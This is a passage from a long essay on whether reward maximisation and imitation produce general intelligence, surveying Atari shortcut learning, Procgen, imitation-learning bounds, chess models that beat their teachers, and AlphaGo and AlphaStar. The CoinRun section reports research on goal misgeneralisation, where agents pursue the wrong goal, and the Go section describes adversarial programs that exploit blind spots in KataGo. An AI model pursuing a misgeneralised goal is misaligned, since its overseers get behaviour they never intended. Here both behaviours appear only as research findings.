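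These results are weaker evidence than they look. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much skill it lost when the game changed. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the amount now usual in Atari research, and its scores varied enormously. An agent that had never become good at Breakout might have scored similarly.

A separate experiment by Kansky and colleagues avoids some of this trouble. They trained the Schema Network and A3C, until both stopped improving, on a small Breakout in which bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours took one away. The bad bricks were placed at random in training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C, which had learned to hit bricks but not which ones to hit,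 showed no preference and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with the extra input.

### Easier games, lower scores

If an agent fails at a harder version of its game, the extra difficulty may be the cause. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore mostly made the games easier or changed things that shouldn't matter. They couldn't edit the games' code, which is proprietary, so they overwrote values in the console's memory during play. They tested DQN and five other methods, one of them published in 2025, on 17 games with one to four changes each. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, more than five weeks of continuous play, and got no practice on the changed versions.

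They also recruited 128 people who were not professional players and assigned each person one of 15 games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then a changed version for another 15. The table gives average scores before and after the change for three games. IMPALA is a method from 2018 that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

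| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

In Pong, the clearest case, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. An agent can return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works until the opponent stops moving. Researchers call this a shortcut. It is hard to detect by inspecting the agent, because maps of the pixels that influence its choice highlight the ball as well as both paddles. Blüml and colleagues argue that only a change to the game exposes it.

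In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. With the monkeys removed, she can climb without being attacked. People scored about five times as much in this version, but the agents scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents in this game put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Because fighting earns points, this may have been a good way to maximise the original score, and the agents may never have needed to learn the rest of the route.

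Some changes raised DQN's score. It rose slightly when all the bricks in Breakout were red, and from about 59,000 to 235,000 in the shooting game StarGunner when the flying enemies stopped moving. IMPALA did best overall. Its average on the changed games stayed above the level of human experts, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

Poor vision is only part of the explanation. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects and their positions, or simplified pictures of them, instead of the raw screen. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did.

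People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, people lost only about 37% of their average score above random play, while DQN lost about 90%.

The comparison favours people in some ways. They always played the changed version second, after more practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. They were also mostly beginners with plenty of room to improve. Their gain in Pong is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and IMPALA played the red Breakout far better than people did, even after losing three quarters of its points. But none of this explains why an agent that scores thousands of points in Kangaroo drops to nothing when the dangers are removed.

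### How many levels are enough?

An agent that always meets the same levels has little reason to learn anything that would work on others. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how well agents' skills carry over to new levels using Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates an almost endless supply of levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels.

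Agents trained on few levels did well on them but much worse on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point even raised the score on the training levels, although a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on some levels helps it with others. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

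Cobbe and colleagues then trained an agent on a fixed sequence of levels, to imitate the way Atari agents train. The agent always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded and went back to the start when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that it had learned "almost nothing" about levels in general. A rising score on a fixed sequence is therefore poor evidence that an agent is learning the game.

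Procgen tests a modest kind of generalisation, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones and have new layouts but familiar rules. An agent that passes has learned one game properly, which is still far from being able to learn another.

### Running past the coin

The DQN agent in the altered Pong loses its skill and misses the ball. An agent can also keep its skill but use it for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They demonstrated it in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but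 it usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

The reward could not have taught the agent to seek the coin rather than the right-hand end of the level. On every training level, the agent reached the coin exactly when it reached the right-hand end, so a reward for either would have given every policy the same score. The agent learned to run right, which was apparently easier, and did very well on $J$.

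To separate this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask which of two explanations fits the agent's behaviour better. One is that it is pursuing some reward $R$, possibly the wrong one. The other is that it is following some fixed routine $d$ without a goal. For a run $\tau$ in the changed environment, the first explanation wins if

$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) > \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

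where $\eta$ is how plausible each reward or routine seemed beforehand. If this holds on average and the agent still collects little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. These sums are usually impossible to compute, so Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid world and relied on observation elsewhere. The distinction can be hard to apply. The Kangaroo agents might be looking for monkeys to punch, or they might simply be lost.

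Other games produced other mistakes:

- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
- Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

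In CoinRun, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent needed more variety in a maze where it had to find some cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

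*CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy. Its agent, ACE, trained with the coin always at the right, then kept learning without reward information in levels where the coin could be elsewhere. It reportedly learned to pursue the coin correctly. If so, it needed experience of the changed levels but no new rewards, so at least part of the problem came from freezing the agent after training.

### Blind spots in Go

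Agents trained on an Atari game might be brittle simply because the game is so limited. Go is a better test, because a Go program trained by self-play faces a huge variety of positions and an opponent that improves along with it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program against a frozen copy of it. They didn't change the rules or the board. The attacker had access to the moves KataGo's network would choose in any position, but not to the network's inner workings. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

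The attacker is a bad player that human amateurs beat, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo fails to protect the ring and loses all of it. Searching more positions helps KataGo only to a degree, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the trick unaided and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

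Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, though, self-play mostly covers positions that the program's own style of play leads to. A strong program is unlikely to try a strategy that it rates as very bad, so it may never learn how to beat one.

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the flaw. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

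KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the self-play games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 91% of games against a network from December 2023 by getting KataGo to give away two stones. Another attacker, which used larger rings, won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

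The second defence was nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns to train against each other. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo beat almost all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train this KataGo, then won 81% of games against it with yet another kind of ring. KataGo examined 512 positions per move in those games. It was harder to beat when it searched more, so the training had given it some protection.

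The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which combines small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Rings beat the transformer too. This largely rules out the type of network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may never explore its own weaknesses.

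People see these rings as minor variations on one idea, and a novice can easily learn to defend against them. KataGo lost to one ring after another in training and still didn't learn a general rule.

### Is the game to blame?

Blüml and colleagues present their results as evidence against the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They conclude that, without the right built-in biases and tests, reward alone does not produce agents that truly understand. A good reply is that the score in ordinary Pong does not favour the more general method, because an agent that watches the opponent's paddle scores just as well as one that watches the ball. Silver and colleagues claimed only that maximising reward requires general abilities in a rich environment, and Pong is a very simple one. The fixed sequence of levels in Procgen also supports this reply, as does CoinRun, where the agent improved greatly after 2%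 of the levels were changed, with the same objective.

In CoinRun, though, this defence depended on someone noticing what needed to vary. The levels already varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, but not in the position of the coin. If designers have to foresee every coincidence that an agent might exploit, much of the generality comes from them, as Glukhov said of the kitchen robot. The natural world might break such coincidences without anyone's help, but none of these experiments tested that.

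KataGo's failure at Go is harder to excuse. The board allows about $10^{172}$ positions, and Tseng and colleagues put the attackers into the training environment, so defending against rings did earn KataGo a reward. It learned to beat those attackers but still lost to new ones. Even if more than nine rounds would have fixed this, a novice can grasp the idea from an explanation, and the more examples a learner needs of such an idea, the more the fault seems to lie with how it learns. This counts against the conjecture that trial and error will produce general abilities in practice, but not against the hypothesis, since a perfect maximiser in an environment full of such attackers would not lose to them.

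The Atari results also show that the learning method affects how well skills survive a change to the game. DQN and IMPALA were trained on the same version of Breakout, using the same scoring. When the paddle and ball were turned red, DQN kept about 3% of its points and IMPALA kept about 25%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother updates may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

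People come to a new game with experience from outside it. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that someone playing Breakout for the first time already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. A person who had never seen anything but Pong, always against the same opponent, might well have learned to watch the wrong paddle too.

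## Can an imitator outperform the people it copies?

Recordings of people contain much of what they know, so imitation might supply the outside experience that people bring to a new game. Small copying mistakes can ruin a long task, so an imitator may do much worse than the people it copies. But their ability doesn't always limit the imitator's, since a language model trained only on the games of weak chess players has played better than any of them.

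### How small mistakes add up

Most machine learning assumes that a system will be tested on the same kind of examples it was trained on. An imitator breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions affect which situation comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's expected loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

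Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each worth one point, and the demonstrator always collects them all. While the imitator is still on the demonstrator's path, it makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$. After its first mistake it is in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it never scores again. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so

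$$\text{expected loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this figure, because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake can lose about twice as many points.

An imitator with a 1% chance of error at each step has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. On average, it loses a little over a third of its 100 points, but only about half a point in a ten-step task.

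Ross and Bagnell's bound is $\varepsilon T^2$, which here comes to 100 points, the entire reward. The bound is higher because their error rate is an average over the whole run. An imitator that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right if someone put it back on the path, also has an average error of 1%, and it can lose all 100 points. If mistakes did not compound and each one lost a single point, the expected loss would be 1 point.

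*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

### Asking the demonstrator for help

In practice, questioning the demonstrator can help a lot. In an early version of the idea, Ross and Bagnell started with the demonstrator in control and gradually handed control to the imitator, which improved results in the racing game Super Tux Kart and in Mario Bros. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes a better-known method, DAgger. The imitator acts for itself, mistakes included, and the demonstrator then marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The imitator trains on these answers as well as the original recordings,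 and the process repeats. For example, if the imitator strays into an unfamiliar corridor of a maze, the demonstrator shows it the way back, and the next version trains on that correction.

How much this helps depends on $\mu$, the most points a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations it reaches itself, its expected loss over $T$ steps is at most $\mu\varepsilon T$. With $\mu = 3$, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 3 points, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. But if the mistake is driving off a cliff, the demonstrator can't recover and $\mu$ can be as large as $T$, so DAgger can't beat the quadratic bound in the worst case.

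DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available and patient. People who wrote the text on the internet cannot tell a language model how they would have continued after each of its mistakes.

The quadratic bound holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. But longer recordings also contain more examples of the demonstrator's rule, so the imitator may learn it better. Foster and colleagues reached their more favourable result for recordings alone by looking at whole runs. If $p$ is the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, the expected loss is at most $pT$, because a run with no departure loses nothing and any other run loses at most $T$ points. They proved that training with the logarithmic loss puts a limit on $p$ that halves when the number of recorded runs doubles and does not depend on $T$, as long as the demonstrator is consistent and one rule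 covers every step. If $p$ is 1%, the imitator loses on average at most 1 point in 100 steps and 2 points in 200.

Their experiments mostly agreed. They trained imitators on the behaviour of other programs. After adjusting for the larger total reward in longer tasks, they found that imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari player fell no further behind the programs they copied as the task got longer. But an imitator that had to close a series of open brackets in the right order did worse on longer series, apparently because these require a more complicated rule.

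The theory also assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's rule, and people may not have one. If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Robots may have a worse problem, because when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), and longer recordings don't help. That is also a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walker did fine even though it moved its joints continuously.

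### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can also predict its demonstrator almost perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose we record a driver's choices ten times a second during a one-minute wait at a red light. The driver chooses to stay put 599 times and to go once. A system that can see the previous action can repeat it and be right 99.8% of the time. If that system controls a stationary car, the car will never pull away.

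de Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified the general problem, which is that an imitator may rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the case in which the misleading cue is the previous action. The result, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, is a system with a low error on recorded data that performs badly once it has to act. Giving the imitator more information can therefore make it a worse driver. If it couldn't see its previous action, it would have had to look at the light.

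This resembles the Atari agent that watched its opponent's paddle in Pong, but the Pong shortcut earned the maximum score throughout training. A score maximiser that sat at a green light would soon miss out on reward, which would push it to try something else. An imitator that learns only from recordings gets no feedback from the results of its own actions. The shortcut does fail to predict the moment when the driver pulls away, but that is only one choice in 600, so training may be slow to correct it.

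Most of the proposed remedies involve intervening in the environment. de Haan and colleagues train policies for many different assumptions about which parts of the input matter, then try them out to see which assumption works. They tested this only in simplified settings designed to mimic the real problem. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the situation in which the system starts, which helps separate real causes from coincidences. Their method needs neither a reward nor further help from the demonstrator, but they applied it only to two simple control tasks. The copycat method can use recordings alone, but only because its designers already know which cue is misleading.

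So imitation can teach a system what people do without teaching it why they do it. Sutton goes further and holds that imitation gives a system no knowledge of the world.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

A perfect imitator of one person will make that person's mistakes. An imitator of many people may not, because different people make different mistakes.

Suppose three players each have to choose between a good move and a bad one. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If they vote, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

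$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

The vote is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time.

A single model can have the same effect as a vote like this. After training on enough of these players' games, it should give the good move a probability of about 0.6. If it then picks moves at random according to its probabilities, it will be right about 60% of the time, like the players. If it always picks the most likely move, it will always be right in this kind of position.

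Most language models can be set between these two extremes with a parameter called the temperature, written $\tau$. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the good move's probability rises from 60% to 69%, and at 0.1 it rises to 98%.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works in real chess. They trained each language model only on games from the website Lichess by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves and result of each game as text, without the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model by playing it against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

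At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't outperform its best demonstrator at that temperature in a simplified setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to supply each example. The model's average reward is then the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's reward.

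The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder. If they blunder in different places, the vote removes most of the blunders.

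When most players make the same mistake, a majority vote is less accurate than a single player. Suppose 40% of players see through a trap and the rest all make the same wrong move. Then a vote of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and a model that always picks the most likely move is wrong every time. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't differ from a 2000-rated one in this way. In common positions, the moves in the stronger players' games were less varied, which fits this explanation, but the comparison covers only three models.

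Zhang and colleagues also proved that if each demonstrator plays well in some situations and guesses in the rest, a model at low temperature can beat all of them, because their guesses cancel out, leaving what they know. This result matters more for general intelligence than the extra rating points do. A model trained on the writings of doctors, lawyers and engineers could be better than any of them across all three fields, even if it never beat the best doctor at medicine. This would be less impressive on Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the model would have needed an enormous amount of experience.

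Both mechanisms only recover good answers that some demonstrators gave. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not devise.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Pretraining might still require abilities that no writer has. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks whether predicting each next word of all the text on the internet would take more intelligence than its smartest writer has.

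Yudkowsky thinks that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write a line, someone can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A reader who has seen only 8633 must factorise it to predict what comes next. This is easy for 8633, but with primes hundreds of digits long it is so hard that widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do it. The writer needs only multiplication in either case. Yudkowsky concludes that the task of GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

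The example does show that predicting text can use more ability than the people who wrote it had. But calling prediction "harder" is a bit misleading, because the tasks are different. Predicting text never requires catching a ball, for example. Human life also presents problems that no human can solve, so it isn't unusual for a task to demand more ability than whoever faces it has.

A model won't necessarily learn what the task demands. Suppose it can't factorise and gives each of the ten digits an equal chance. Its loss is then $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on every digit of the first prime. If such digits make up one in a billion of the tokens in its training data, learning to predict them perfectly would reduce its average loss by about 0.0000000023. Getting slightly better at predicting punctuation would reduce it far more. Even if the reduction from factorising were larger, training might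 never find a fast method, and the model might be too small to carry one out.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore has the same gap as the argument that reward is enough, because both describe a perfect learner, not a real one. It is more convincing for skills that would improve prediction across a lot of text, such as following a proof or tracking what each character in a story knows. Even for these skills, it gives a reason for training to favour them but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

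A superhuman predictor might also behave in an ordinary way. A perfect predictor of 1000-rated chess players would foresee their blunders, perhaps because it had worked out much better moves. If it played by sampling from its predictions, it would blunder as often as they do. Getting it to play the better moves would take something extra, such as a reward for winning.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system trained to predict the next token can't be doing anything more interesting. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts tokens, a human brain predicts its next sensory input, and we don't conclude from this that people can't think. The comparison is fair, but it only removes an objection, because knowing what a system was trained to predict doesn't tell us how well it thinks.

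### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, also think that copying human behaviour is extremely hard, but they conclude that it won't happen. They claim to have proved that no practical method can learn even roughly human-like behaviour from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect recordings of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

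$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If a person might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, guessing works 1% of the time, and $A$ only has to do slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

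The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which another researcher had already shown to be hard. The task is to decide, from examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the labelled examples, as though the labels were human behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, the perfect program must exist. If many attempts all failed, the perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. A fast learner would therefore quickly solve a problem believed to have no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner can exist. They say the resources needed become astronomical as situations get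 more complicated. They call today's systems "decoys" that look human-like only because the tests are too easy.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof mistakenly treats the labels as though they were human behaviour. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method succeeds on any source of examples that a computer can sample from efficiently. But Dr. Ingenia wants to learn only from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on the strange cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

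Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks have been doing this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. It uses no facts about people, so the same conclusion would follow if we replaced human behaviour with any other task.

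One could try to repair the proof by finding real human behaviour that can't be learned. For example, a person with pen and paper can follow an encryption procedure whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the person's intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. It might also include computer code for the procedure. If we hide both the steps and the key, prediction may well be impossible, but then we have removed the information that anyone would need. Similarly, a model that can't complete Yudkowsky's list of primes fails at a tiny part of human behaviour, and most people can't complete it either.

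Learning methods also have built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, which suit some tasks better than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images. No single method is best for every possible source of data, but one could still be good for human data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that such a method exists for all of human behaviour.

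His objection to the proof seems decisive to me. The conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw about existing systems is also harder to believe because they required Dr. Ingenia only to beat chance. Language models choose a plausible next word far more often than blind guessing would, even after thousands of words of context, though they may still differ from people in important ways.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue on other grounds that general machine intelligence is impossible. They say that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour we cannot model accurately, and that a machine would need accurate models to cope with open-ended environments. The claim that it would need them is the weak point, because people cope with these environments using very inaccurate models of the weather, the economy and one another.

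A correct proof that machines can't learn to behave like people would not settle whether they can be as capable as people. For example, Zhang and colleagues' chess models became stronger by leaving out the blunders of the players they copied, which made them less like any one of those players.

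## What happens when imitation comes first and winning second?

Two of DeepMind's game-playing systems, AlphaGo and AlphaStar, began by copying people and then trained to win. In Go, DeepMind later left out the human games, and the program became stronger. In the video game StarCraft II, leaving out human games produced a player worse than the weakest built-in opponent.

### Go with and without human games

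*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the training of the first AlphaGo. A neural network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted the human move in 57% of positions it hadn't trained on. A copy of this network then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

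Neither network looks ahead, so AlphaGo adds a tree search, which simulates sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The search needs one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who is winning. Silver and colleagues trained the estimating network on self-play games, because a version trained on human games mostly memorised their results. For suggesting moves, though, the imitator worked better than the stronger copy. The researchers think this is because people consider a variety of good moves, whereas the copy had learned to focus on a single best move.

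AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play and never saw a human game. Its single network gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the result of the game, $v$. A search guided by the network then produces better probabilities, $\pi_a$, and AlphaGo Zero uses those to choose its move. When the game ends with result $z$, which is 1 or −1, training adjusts the network to lower

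$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term improves the estimate of who is winning. The second is the behaviour cloning loss with the search in place of the human demonstrator. The network learns to guess immediately what it would otherwise have found by searching. This improves the next search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. So AlphaGo Zero still imitates, but its demonstrator is itself with more time to think.

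After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but was first trained on human games and also used hand-crafted features, so this match doesn't show how much difference the human games made.

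Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. The human-trained player was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. By the end, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted fewer of the moves professionals played (49.0% against 54.3%) but was more accurate about who would win their games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

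For the first AlphaGo, even small improvements in predicting human moves made the program much stronger. Prediction accuracy stopped being a good guide to strength once a program could learn from something better than human moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then later preferred variations that nobody had known. It took much longer to learn ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early.

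Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of Go and applied almost the same settings to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
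| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each, as it had with the Atari games. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and send armies against each other in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only what their own units can see. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions before it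 learns whether it has won.

AlphaStar first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. It then trained further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. After this training, it was better than about 84% of human players, but its average rating was about 3,700, far below the ratings of the experts in the second set. Unlike the chess models that outperformed their teachers, it probably played worse than most of the people it had copied.

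The second stage was a league of agents that played against one another. An agent that plays only against itself can cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock may learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. In the league, "main agents" try to beat everyone, including frozen copies of past agents. "Main exploiters" only have to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and "league exploiters" look for strategies that beat the whole league. The exploiters needn't be good all-round players, and training regularly resets many of them to the original imitator so that they find new strategies.

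Main agents play most often against the past agents they struggle to beat. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, its probability of playing that opponent is proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $p$ is a positive number. With $p = 1$ and three opponents that it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would play them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of these games. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Exploiters only help with the weaknesses they find, and training against a series of attackers later failed to remove KataGo's weaknesses in Go.

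AlphaStar kept learning from people during this stage. It received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. In some games it also received rewards for following a human player's build order, the sequence in which a player produces their first buildings and units.

An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018, but it had some unfair advantages. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that it sometimes averaged over 500 actions per minute in combat for more than five seconds, with perfect accuracy, and found no clear case of a human doing the same. AlphaStar could also watch all its units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. For the 2019 tests, DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar could act and gave it a camera. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*,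 argues that this camera was still easier to use than a human player's. After 44 days in the league, AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked players and had reached the highest rank, Grandmaster, with all three races.

### Why did StarCraft need human games?

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much AlphaStar depended on human games, using one map and one race. On their scale, a player that does nothing scores 0.

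| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| The game's "very easy" built-in opponent | 418 |
| The game's "elite" built-in opponent | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
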